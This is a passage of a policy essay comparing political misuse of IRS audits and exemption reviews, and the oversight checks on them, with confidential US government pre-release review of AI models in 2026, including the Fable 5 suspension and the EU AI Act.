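The judge did not cancel the private agreement or the immunity it included. A footnote explains that the agreement's validity was not before her. Some news coverage misreported this. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did an Appeals Court Side With a Judge*, for example, states that a judge had struck down the settlement and taken away Trump's immunity from audits. Her remark about section 7217 is a federal judge's considered view of the law, but it did not require the IRS to resume or continue any audit.

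The fund collapsed sooner. Blanche told the House on June 2 that it would not go ahead, but he did not withdraw the ban on audits. In a separate lawsuit, whose plaintiffs include the IRS employees' union, the Justice Department issued a statement about the ban. In a court filing quoted in Mitchell's *Notes from the Front*, the department was criticized for claiming in that statement to narrow the ban without rescinding it. Two days after Williams's ruling, Warren and Wyden (2026) asked the IRS whether it had carried out any part of Blanche's order, and whether its employees could still investigate Trump if they suspected he had broken the tax laws.

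On September 29 a federal appeals court declined to suspend the sanctions (Gardenswartz 2026, *Appeals court rejects bid to block sanctions*). The judges noted that Trump's side had offered no evidence that the lawsuit was not collusive. The former prosecutor Harry Litman expects Williams to examine the legality of the whole arrangement next (*Eleventh Circuit Smacks Down Trump's Bid to Block Sanctions in IRS Case*). In late October the government asked the appeals court to reverse her ban on citing the deal (Glover 2026, *Gov't Urges 11th Circ. To Lift Sanctions Over Trump-IRS Deal*).

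At that point, the sanctions stood and Blanche's order on audits had been neither withdrawn nor struck down. The IRS's general policy is to examine every president's returns, so the order could affect actual audits. But section 6103 keeps Trump's tax information confidential, as it does anyone else's, so the public cannot find out from the IRS whether it has stopped auditing him.

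## Congress, inspectors general and courts as checks

Walters and Shultz stopped the McGovern list from inside the government. When insiders carry out a political request, or start the misuse themselves, taxpayers depend on people outside the IRS. Congress can hold hearings, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) can read the files, and judges can order officials to produce documents.

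A check on the political misuse of tax scrutiny might prevent the misuse, detect it, prove it, or repair the harm, and it can succeed at one of these while failing at the rest. The time each check took matters as much as its result, because a group that closed while waiting for a decision gains little from winning its case afterward.

### Congress and the Nixon White House

Congress learned of the White House's plans for the IRS from John Dean, who had helped make them, not from its own oversight of the agency. Dean described the plans to the Senate in June 1973, more than three years after H. R. Haldeman obtained the report on George Wallace.

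The Joint Committee's staff, who may read tax returns, obtained Walters's list in July and finished checking the names within six months. But the committee did not learn what the Special Service Staff did until 1973, when the unit had been running for about four years. The committee's right to see tax files was of little use until someone told it which files to ask for.

On July 29, 1974, the House Judiciary Committee voted 28 to 10 for a second article of impeachment against Nixon. In the article's first paragraph, which concerned the IRS, the committee alleged that Nixon had "endeavored to obtain" confidential information from tax returns "for purposes not authorized by law" and had tried to cause tax audits or investigations "to be initiated or conducted in a discriminatory manner" (*Impeachment of Richard M. Nixon, President of the United States*, 1974). The committee accused him of acting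 both personally and through subordinates, and of violating citizens' constitutional rights.

The word "endeavored" was important because Walters had refused to act on the list. The committee could charge Nixon with the attempt without showing that the IRS had audited any opponent. It also did not have to identify a crime, since its staff had advised that impeachment covers serious abuses of office whether or not they are criminal.

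The committee had 21 Democrats and 17 Republicans, so at least seven Republicans must have voted for the article. One of the Democrats, John Conyers, had been on the list of 20 opponents that Charles Colson gave Dean.

The vote was less clearly a verdict on the IRS charge itself. The article had four other paragraphs, on matters such as FBI wiretaps and a secret investigative unit in the White House, and it accused Nixon of "one or more" of these abuses, so a member could have voted for it without accepting the IRS paragraph. The full House never voted on the articles because Nixon resigned on August 9, according to the Associated Press' *The articles of impeachment against Nixon*.

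Congress made its lasting repairs by changing the law. It restricted access to tax files in 1976, but did not make requests like Dean's a crime until it passed section 7217 in 1998, 26 years after he visited Walters.

### When members of Congress wanted more scrutiny

Members of Congress have also pushed the IRS to scrutinize groups they later accused it of mistreating. In 1969 a Senate subcommittee criticized the agency for doing too little about activist organizations, and the subcommittee's staff then worked with the Special Service Staff. The Joint Committee knew nothing of the unit's work, and the subcommittee staff had little reason to expose work they were helping with.

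Members of Congress put milder pressure on the IRS before 2013. In September 2010 Max Baucus, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, asked the agency to check whether politically active nonprofits were abusing their exemptions. Two Republicans on his committee, Orrin Hatch and Jon Kyl, told the IRS that such an investigation might violate free speech rights. In early 2012 Senator Chuck Schumer and other Democrats urged the IRS to stop groups devoted to federal elections from claiming to promote social welfare, and said they would introduce legislation if the agency did not write new rules.

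None of these letters asked the IRS to choose groups by ideology, and Baucus wrote his letter six months after the IRS began searching for Tea Party names. Lawmakers are entitled to ask an agency to enforce the law. But the letters left IRS managers with one party demanding more enforcement and the other demanding less, and the legal test was too vague for them to satisfy either.

Congress has usually investigated the IRS hardest when the president belonged to the other party. Democrats controlled Congress when it investigated Nixon, as Republicans did when it ordered the 1997 inquiry into audits of President Clinton's opponents. Republicans also held the House during the 2013 exemption controversy. The Church Committee is a partial exception. Its Democratic majority exposed the audits of right-wing groups under Kennedy, but more than a decade after they began.

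In 2025 and 2026 Republicans held Congress and the White House, and most of the questions came from Democrats who could not issue subpoenas. According to Capitol Releases, 16 House members asked the IRS in April 2026 whether the president, the Treasury secretary or their staffs had requested audits of particular taxpayers. They also asked what protections employees had if they refused to take part in political enforcement.

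That spring Frank Bisignano, the agency's chief executive, told the Senate Finance Committee that President Trump's attacks on his opponents had "no influence" on the IRS. Senators Wyden and Warnock quoted this assurance in their September letter to him and the Treasury secretary (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). They requested documents within two weeks and asked whether anyone had told the IRS to act against particular groups before the November election. Bisignano's assurance carries some weight because lying to Congress is a crime, but Congress still needs the documents to check it.

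The election produced new Democratic majorities, and Talking Points Memo expects them to revive congressional oversight. Starting in January 2027, their committee chairs will be able to request tax files in writing. If Trump's officials did direct audits in 2025, Congress will have waited more than a year to look at the evidence, mainly because Republicans held the majority.

### What the tax inspector general can do

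The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) is supposed to watch the IRS whichever party controls Congress. Before 1998, the IRS's own inspection branch investigated its employees and reported to the commissioner. Congress replaced the branch with TIGTA, which is outside the IRS, because it doubted that inspectors could be independent of the agency that employed them. In an extreme example from the Nixon years, Vernon Acree ran the inspection branch while passing tax information to the White House, so an employee who suspected him would have had to complain to Acree's own staff.

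TIGTA can see the tax files that section 6103 bars outsiders from seeing. In 2013 this let its inspectors compare applications that the IRS had set aside with hundreds it had not, which no applicant or reporter could have done. According to TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), its agents can also serve subpoenas, carry out searches and make arrests, and it can report suspected crimes directly to the Justice Department. Its duties include investigating misconduct by IRS employees and attempts by outsiders to corrupt them.

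The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) can recommend changes but cannot order the IRS to make them. In 2013 the IRS resisted two of its recommendations until President Obama stepped in. TIGTA is also part of the Treasury and reports to the Treasury secretary as well as to Congress. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also performed the duties of IRS commissioner, so TIGTA reported to the person running the agency it oversaw. The 1998 reform was meant to end that arrangement.

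### Why the 2013 audit came so late

TIGTA published its findings in May 2013, 38 months after an employee in Cincinnati began searching for Tea Party applications. Its inspectors started work 27 months after the search began. They spent eight months examining files and interviewing staff, then three months writing the report and getting the IRS's reply.

At first, applicants could see only their own delays, and a slow tax office is not suspicious by itself. After the IRS sent long questionnaires in January 2012, groups could compare letters. Press coverage followed within weeks, members of Congress complained, and the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) began selecting files in June.

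People inside the agency knew about the criteria much earlier, but Lois Lerner treated the matter as a problem for managers to fix. The duty to report forbidden requests to TIGTA did not apply, because no president or cabinet member had asked for an audit. Hatch and Kyl had suggested in 2010 that an inspector general review any investigation that followed from Baucus's letter, but they were concerned about groups that were already active, and the problem was in the handling of applications.

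The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) chooses its audits based on legal requirements, requests from congressional committees, and its own planning. It might have caught the delays in 2011 if it had checked a random sample of applications every year. Instead, it waited for complaints, so oversight depended on victims noticing a pattern that confidentiality hid from them.

### TIGTA since January 2025

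President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general in the first days of his second term. According to Government Executive's *Newest inspector general nominees show shift from overtly political backgrounds* (2026), most of the replacements the Senate has confirmed had worked in one of his administrations, though at least two of his three latest nominees had experience in an inspector general's office.

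TIGTA has had only two inspectors general appointed by a president, according to Don't Mess With Taxes. The second, J. Russell George, who led the 2013 audit, died in January 2024. Heather Hill was acting inspector general by October 2025 and was still in charge in July 2026. An acting head who has just seen 17 colleagues lose their jobs has an obvious reason for caution, though she may be entirely independent in practice.

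Democrats asked Hill to investigate at least three matters. One request, from October 2025, concerned a reported plan to use the IRS's criminal unit against left-leaning groups (House Ways and Means Committee Democrats' *Media Report of IRS Targeting* (2025) reproduces the letter). Senator Warren's office (2026) released another request in May 2026, about the order that barred audits of Trump's past returns.

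The July 2026 request concerned Kenneth Kies, the acting chief counsel of the IRS and an assistant Treasury secretary, who had just left both jobs. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Kies had warned that political officials risked breaking section 7217. More than a dozen Democratic senators wrote that, if this was true, the administration had fired him for trying to follow the law. The White House said he was not a team player and difficult to work with, according to the Associated Press's *Democrats urge IRS watchdog to find out why a top lawyer who clashed with White House left his job* (2026).

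Kies would be a valuable witness. He had once been Trump's private lawyer and had recused himself from Trump's tax matters, so his reported concern was presumably about other taxpayers. TIGTA could ask him which audits worried him and then read the files. TIGTA is not known to have published findings on any of the three requests. That could mean it is investigating quietly, as it should with a possible crime, or not investigating at all.

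TIGTA has kept criticizing the IRS on other subjects. FedScoop's *IRS systems were accessible to thousands of staffers on leave, watchdog finds* describes TIGTA's finding that about 17,000 employees who had agreed to resign could still access the agency's main network while on leave. In the six months to March 2026, TIGTA issued 17 reports and completed 881 investigations with a reduced staff. This work shows that TIGTA still functions, but a report on computer access does not show whether it would accuse a White House official of a crime.

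The best evidence so far about the IRS's investigations of left-wing groups comes from the press. Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026) quotes The New York Times, which had seen most of an internal memo but did not know where the investigations stood. Journalists also publicized the secret unit's files in 1973 and the applicants' complaints in 2012 before any official body had reported on them.

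### A lawsuit over $13.16

In December 1973, four months after Alexander abolished the Special Service Staff, a federal court ruled that the IRS had refused the Center on Corporate Responsibility a tax exemption for political reasons (Richey 1973, *Center on Corporate Responsibility, Inc. v. Shultz*). The Center pressed companies to act on pollution and job discrimination. Formally, it was suing for a refund of $13.16 in employment taxes.

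The Center applied to become a charity in September 1970. IRS officials objected to its proxy contests, in which it sought shareholders' votes against a company's management. At a meeting in June 1972, the officials indicated that the Center would qualify if it stopped the contests. The Center changed its name and charter and left the contests to a separate organization. That autumn, the IRS's exempt organizations branch drafted a letter approving the exemption.

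In January 1973 the IRS's chief counsel, a political appointee, asked to see the file before the letter went out. His lawyers reviewed it and unanimously supported approval. The file then went to his deputy, Roger Barth, who had earlier asked John Ehrlichman for permission before the IRS interviewed Nixon's friend Bebe Rebozo. In April, Barth gave it to an employee in another office who had never worked on the case. Working at home in the evenings, she wrote a refusal of about 80 pages in less than a week. The Center sued on May 2, and the IRS rejected its application two weeks later.

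Dean's testimony to the Senate that June gave the Center's lawyers a reason to suspect the White House. Judge Charles Richey granted them discovery, which let them look for evidence in government files. In the IRS's file, they found an official's handwritten notes with the words "perhaps White House pressure."

The White House searched its files poorly both times. The first search left out the papers of Colson, Ehrlichman, Haldeman, Dean and Caulfield, the men most likely to have written about the subject. The second produced four documents but not the memos Dean had already described in public. The White House claimed all four were privileged, and it refused to hand over a tape of Nixon, Dean and Haldeman discussing how to use the IRS against their enemies. The IRS said searching its files would be too much work.

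Courts can penalize a party that withholds evidence, and Richey did so by treating the Center's accusation as established for the purposes of the case. This power is important when officials hold all the files, and here it kept the government from winning by hiding the only documents that could prove the charge.

The ruling carries more weight as law than as evidence of what happened. Richey did not find a message from the White House about the Center, and because of the penalty he did not need to. Still, the file's unusual route makes political interference likely, and Richey had read the four documents, which he described as White House memos about using the IRS against groups that opposed the administration. He also found that the Center was entitled to its exemption regardless of any interference. The IRS claimed that the Center had improperly supported its sister organization, but the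 amount at issue was $89.16 out of a budget of more than $80,000.

Judge Richey ordered the IRS to recognize the Center as a charity. But the Center had closed on July 31, more than four months earlier, after donors had waited almost three years for an answer.

### The right to sue after 270 days

Orders like Richey's soon became hard to win. In May 1974 the Supreme Court held in *Bob Jones University v. Simon* that a charity generally cannot sue to keep its exemption before the IRS has tried to collect any tax. In 1976 Congress gave charities another route by letting them ask a court to rule on their applications after 270 days.

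TIGTA found that 32 of the charities in the Cincinnati queue could have sued by the end of May 2012, and that 38 more might be able to if they waited long enough. None of the 32 had sued by February 2013.

A lawsuit was probably a poor remedy for groups whose applications had stalled. A new group with little money would have had to pay a lawyer to get a decision that the IRS might have issued the following week anyway. The court would have ruled on whether the group qualified, without examining why its application was delayed or how other applications had been handled. Most of the applicants could not have sued, because social welfare groups did not gain that right until the end of 2015. Still, court filings are public, and even a few suits in 2011 might have revealed the queue of stalled applications before TIGTA did.

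### The lawsuits over exemption screening

Z Street, a pro-Israel group in Pennsylvania, applied to become a charity in December 2009 and sued the following August, before the 270 days were up. It alleged that an IRS employee had told its lawyer the agency was scrutinizing groups connected with Israel in case their views contradicted the administration's policy. An IRS manager said instead that Israel had a higher risk of terrorism and that the agency wanted to be sure charitable money did not fund it.

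If the manager was right, the IRS had a tax-law reason to ask questions. But the government first argued that the court could not hear the case, partly because Z Street should have waited and used the 270-day remedy. In June 2015 a federal appeals court rejected this argument because the group was objecting to a biased process, which a ruling on whether it qualified for exemption would not have addressed. By then Z Street had spent almost five years establishing that it could sue. It received its exemption in 2016 and an apology in a settlement in 2018.

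Three more cases began in May 2013, within weeks of TIGTA's report. True the Vote, a Texas group that trains election observers and had applied for tax-exempt status in 2010, filed one of them. Linchpins of Liberty filed another with 40 other conservative groups. After the IRS approved most of these applicants, a judge dismissed both suits, ruling that there was nothing left to decide.

An appeals court partly revived the groups' lawsuits against the IRS in August 2016. It would not let the groups seek money from individual officials, but it found that the IRS had not proved that it had stopped discriminating for good. Two applicants were still waiting, and the agency said it did not process applications from groups that were suing it. The judges compared this to the novel *Catch-22*, because suing to end the delay prolonged it.

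NorCal Tea Party Patriots brought the fourth case in Cincinnati, on behalf of more than 400 groups. It asked for the list of organizations the IRS had set aside, and the agency replied that section 6103 made the names confidential. In March 2016 an appeals court disagreed and told the IRS to hand over the list. The ruling matters beyond this case because plaintiffs need to know who was in a group of applicants to show that officials singled it out.

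The Trump administration settled the NorCal and Linchpins cases in October 2017. The NorCal groups received $3.5 million, which comes to less than $9,000 each before legal costs. The Linchpins plaintiffs got no money. But the IRS admitted it was wrong to screen them "based on their names or policy positions," delay their applications, and demand unnecessary information, and it offered its "sincere apology." The court's order declared that officials must not treat applicants differently solely because of their names, lawful opinions or political associations. True the Vote settled on similar terms a few months later.

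The IRS's admission in the settlement is weaker evidence than findings at trial would have been, because a new administration was admitting its predecessor's faults and the Linchpins groups' lead lawyer, Jay Sekulow, was by then also one of Trump's personal lawyers. But TIGTA had already established the facts the IRS admitted in 2013, under Obama, so there is little reason to doubt them. The settlement came more than seven years after the screening began and did not resolve the dispute over motive.

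A court can act faster when the disputed decision is part of a case it is already hearing. In 2026 Judge Kathleen Williams ruled on Trump's settlement with the IRS eight weeks after he dropped his suit, but her ruling left the ban on auditing his past returns in place. Warren and Wyden argue that the Justice Department had no authority to settle the lawsuit by promising to end unrelated audits. That argument is hard to bring before a judge because the person spared an audit will not complain, and other taxpayers usually have no right to sue over someone else's taxes.

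### What the correction cost

The 2013 scandal ended the IRS's use of group names to select applications for extra scrutiny, but it also made the agency more reluctant to enforce the limits on campaigning. Managers had already been avoiding audits of political groups. Now they had even less reason to open one, because an audit could bring them before a congressional committee, while leaving the group alone carried almost no risk. This reluctance benefited groups that broke the rules as much as those that had been questioned unfairly.

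Congress also blocked the most useful reform. TIGTA had recommended that the Treasury explain how to measure a social welfare group's "primary activity," because confusion over the term had contributed to the delays. In November 2013 the Treasury and the IRS proposed a rule that listed specific activities as political, including voter registration drives and events with candidates shortly before an election. They received more than 150,000 comments, and groups on the left and right objected that the rule would restrict ordinary civic work. The IRS withdrew the proposal in May 2014 to rewrite it. In 2016 Congress barred the agency from spending money on a new version, and later spending bills repeated the ban.

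The critics had a good case against that draft, which would have counted even nonpartisan voter drives as political activity. A permanent ban on writing any rule is harder to defend, because it leaves the vague test in place.

The IRS budget is a less clear example, because the cuts started before the scandal. Congress reduced it from $12.1 billion to $11.8 billion for 2012, and the IRS offered buyouts to 5,400 of its 95,000 employees. By 2015 the budget was about $10.9 billion. Republicans cited the treatment of Tea Party groups as a reason to spend less on the IRS, but they had already wanted to cut its budget.

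The much larger losses of 2025 had other causes. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that the IRS had 17,517 employees in auditing and collections in January 2026, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal year 2024, and attributes the decline to the administration's cost-cutting. El Cronista's *If you owe the IRS, Tuesday's vote won't save your paycheck* reports that the administration has asked Congress to cut enforcement funding in the next budget from nearly $5 billion to $4.1 billion, and that a House Republican bill would provide $3.6 billion.

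A smaller tax agency is not necessarily less prone to political misuse. *IRS gives tax-exempt groups closer scrutiny* (Cohn, 2026) reported that officials were trying to improve compliance among exempt groups with the help of whistleblowers. If the IRS can examine only a few of the groups people report, its officials have to pass over many similar cases, which gives them more room to choose for political reasons. Investigators looking for bias would also have fewer audits to compare.

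### The checks compared

The times below run from the start of the misuse, or from the application in the Center's case.

| Check | Prevent? | Detect? | Prove? | Repair? | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress and Nixon's requests | No | Yes, through Dean | Attempts, yes | New laws in 1976 and 1998 | Three years to Dean's testimony, four to the committee's vote |
| Congress and the Special Service Staff | No, a subcommittee encouraged it | Only after press reports | Yes | Alexander had already closed the unit | Five to six years to the staff studies |
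| TIGTA and exemption screening | No | Yes, after complaints | Criteria and delays, but not motive | In part, through its recommendations | Three years and two months |
| Center on Corporate Responsibility's suit | No | In part, from the IRS's file | By court penalty | Exemption, after the group had closed | Three years and three months |
| 270-day remedy, up to February 2013 | No | No | No | No, since none of the 32 eligible charities sued | No result |
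| NorCal and Linchpins suits | No | Added the list of applicants | By admission, without a trial | Apology for Linchpins, $3.5 million for NorCal | More than seven years |

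## What confidential review of AI developers could invite

The US government has tested some AI models before their release since at least 2024, a practice called pre-release review. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework for it, with a leading role for security agencies. Like tax audits, reviews under this framework take place in confidence and depend heavily on officials' judgment, so they may tempt politicians for the same reasons. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

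1. Reviewers hold secret information about developers and have wide discretion.
2. Delay alone hurts a developer, even if the reviewers find nothing wrong.
3. Political superiors can reach the reviewers.
4. Outsiders cannot compare how reviewers treat different developers.
5. Officials can therefore use review to punish or reward developers for reasons unrelated to safety.

The conclusion is about what officials could do, so it can be true even if nobody has yet abused the process. American practice in 2026 supports some of the premises better than others.

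### A framework that only invited companies have seen

In October 2026, basic facts about the US arrangements were still unknown. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models the government's framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The public part is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models," based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the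 government choose these partners together.

Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any power to require a license. Trump had called off an earlier signing because he did not want to slow innovation. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

The order provides for a threshold that determines which models are covered, but it doesn't specify a standard for passing the review or what happens if officials dislike what they find. Those details may be in the framework that officials finished by early August. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials briefed a handful of invited companies and told them the document would stay private. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that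 one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal agencies for the records. The government released 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them. On October 30 the government declined to hand over the key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of the withheld records, which include the seven-page framework and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a model.

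The government argues that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security," and that the partners' names come from companies' confidential customer lists. A White House spokesperson told TechRadar (*Federal agencies sued*) that officials need not broadcast information just because it is unclassified.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to score just below the threshold. The IRS hides its scoring formula for a similar reason, but it publishes its audit procedures and taxpayers' rights of appeal. The government withheld the whole AI framework and said it could not separate any part for release.

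Choosing the trusted partners also lets officials reward people. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, describes a hypothetical in which the government gives the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election but refuses the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have no way to notice because the partners' names are secret.

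### Anthropic's nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 9 the AI developer Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organizations to use in defending computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both off for everyone.

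The Commerce Department used export-control law, which governs the sale of sensitive technology abroad. The models were already out and officials had not yet written the voluntary framework, so this was not a pre-release review. But other developers saw what the government could do to a company that had released a model officials considered unsafe.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's side of the story, as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a working cyberweapon. He said officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

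Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a different account. The company said the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It believed the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every model the company had tested, including several weaker ones, could produce the report's one example of how to exploit a flaw.

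Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but some outside opinion supports its view. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* cites Katie Moussouris, who runs a cybersecurity company, as saying that such information helps defenders far more than attackers. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, considered both Anthropic's old and new safeguards extremely strong.

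The department's letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, did not resolve the dispute. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company needs a license to export something. The main regulation the letter cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet the order covered all foreign nationals. The essay also doubts that answering a foreigner's typed question counts as an export. Rozenshtein found the legal basis at least plausible. Just Security notes that the government does not make such letters public, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

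Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce." Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work with its testers, and a large amount of computing power. The company presented these promises as extending nearly two years of cooperation. But a company is in a weak position to refuse what officials want while its best product is off the market.

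Several facts make a political motive conceivable. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

Other facts suggest the motive was security. The action followed a specific report, apparently from one of Anthropic's investors, and ended within three weeks, once the new filter was ready. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary but said it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt the company. The Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate. No published document or witness account shows that politics caused the action.

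The best comparison would be a developer that had better relations with the White House and also refused to withdraw a model after a similar report, but no such case is publicly known. Even the claim that Anthropic refused comes from only one side.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, officials also delayed a product from its main rival, OpenAI. The company had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a general launch.

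This counts against the idea that the administration was interested only in Anthropic. It may also have had an innocent reason for treating the two companies differently, because OpenAI agreed to the government's request and Anthropic, according to Sacks, did not.

It also shows how little "voluntary" may mean. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the same day, argued that the June order had created a system of involuntary approval in practice. OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's model off the market, so it had reason to doubt that a request was optional. When a company agrees to wait, courts also have no order to block. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have required licenses without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

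The delays were short. Fable was unavailable for 19 days and GPT-5.6 waited 12 days for approval, while the political groups still in the IRS's queue in December 2012 had waited an average of 574 days. But developers replace their models so often that even a few weeks matter. If a model leads the market for six months, 19 days is about a tenth of its best earning period. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could help Chinese competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI survived these delays easily enough, but a small company with one product might not.

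### The White House's access to reviewers

The premise that political superiors can influence the reviewers has the strongest support, because the June order gives those superiors a formal role. The NSA director must consult two White House officials, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, before deciding which models are covered. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent shared responsibility for designing the framework.

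White House officials also intervened at CAISI, which had tested models since the Biden administration and published some of its findings. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relying on unnamed sources, reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and others told the unit to stop publishing assessments while the government put the order into effect. In April, the White House had asked CAISI's new head to resign days after he started. He had worked at Anthropic, and some officials thought he was asked to resign because of the administration's quarrel with the company.

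A White House spokeswoman said that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. A president's security advisers should help decide how the country handles models that can attack computer networks. They can do that by setting general policy, without asking how the review of one company's model is going, but no public rule separates policymaking from such inquiries.

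A court has already found that the administration punished an AI developer for its opinions, though not through confidential review. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk," a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage.

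On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that this was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The officials had supplied much of the evidence themselves. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" online. The government's whole written justification was a four-page memo that complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Two days after the date on the memo, its author told Anthropic that they were "very close" to agreeing on a new contract, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

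The ruling makes the argument's conclusion more believable because it shows senior officials using a security power against a developer that had criticized them. It doesn't prove that the Commerce Department had the same motive in June, when it acted under a different law and on different evidence. Lin could identify the motive partly because Trump and Hegseth had announced it, and a reviewer who simply delays a file would leave a judge much less evidence of motive.

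In this case, officials can also easily confuse a company that is careless about security with one that argues with them, a difficulty that tax audits seldom raise. A reviewer may have good reason to ask whether a developer can be trusted to fix a dangerous flaw, and the developer's past dealings with the government are relevant to that. The IRS had a similar problem with groups whose political activity it was required to assess.

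### The EU's written rules

The European Union has set out its reviewers' powers and duties in a public law, the AI Act of 2024. The Act assigns supervision of general-purpose AI models to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect in August 2026, so little is known yet about how it will use them.

Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and the Commission publishes a list of these models. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, computing power is only a rough screen, since developers can stay below a limit or make a model more capable after training with little extra computing. That criticism of the number is fair, but a developer can at least check whether officials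 have applied it to a competitor, which it could not do if the threshold were classified.

When the AI Office demands documents, it must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. It can test a model itself if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating systemic risks. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The fine for not complying can reach 3 percent of the developer's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

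Developers in Europe also do not need the AI Office's approval before they release a model. A reviewer cannot hold up a launch by doing nothing, so delay is much less useful for putting pressure on a developer. But a dangerous model could be on sale before anyone in government has tested it.

The Act does less about secrecy and political pressure. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential and may request only the information they strictly need, which protects developers but also prevents outsiders from comparing developers' files. The AI Office answers to commissioners whom national governments nominate, so it is not an independent agency. The Act has no equivalent of section 7217, the US law against asking for an audit of a particular taxpayer.

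### Objections to the comparison with taxes

There are too few leading AI developers for anyone to detect bias by comparing numbers. Suppose that five companies each submit two models a year, and that each review has a 20 percent chance of running late for ordinary reasons. The chance that both of a given company's reviews run late is 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), and the chance that this happens to at least one of the five is about 18 percent (1 − 0.96⁵). A company with two delays in a year would feel singled out, but chance alone would produce such a company about once every five or six years.

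But with so few cases, an inspector could use a better method and read all ten AI files in full. The IRS makes thousands of selection decisions, and investigators have struggled to learn about the cases it dropped. The public can also see when each AI model is released, though not why one took longer. The objection is therefore a reason to rely less on statistical checks and more on good records.

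A second objection is that AI companies are rich enough to hire lawyers and can get press attention, unlike a local Tea Party group waiting to hear from the IRS in Cincinnati. Anthropic did both, and it won its case over the supply chain label. But a developer has to deal with the same officials again when its next model is ready. Anthropic publicly criticized the June 12 order but also called it a misunderstanding, and by the end of the month it was praising its cooperation with the government. In September, Altman described the review of OpenAI's Astra model as "productive." Both companies may have been sincere, but they also had a commercial reason to say these things, so their public statements are poor evidence of how officials treat them.

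Wealth offers even less protection against favoritism. A company whose model passes review quickly will not complain, and its competitors may never learn how thorough the review was. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* points out that secrecy casts doubt on approvals as well as refusals. When the review is secret, even an honest reviewer cannot show that a company earned its approval.

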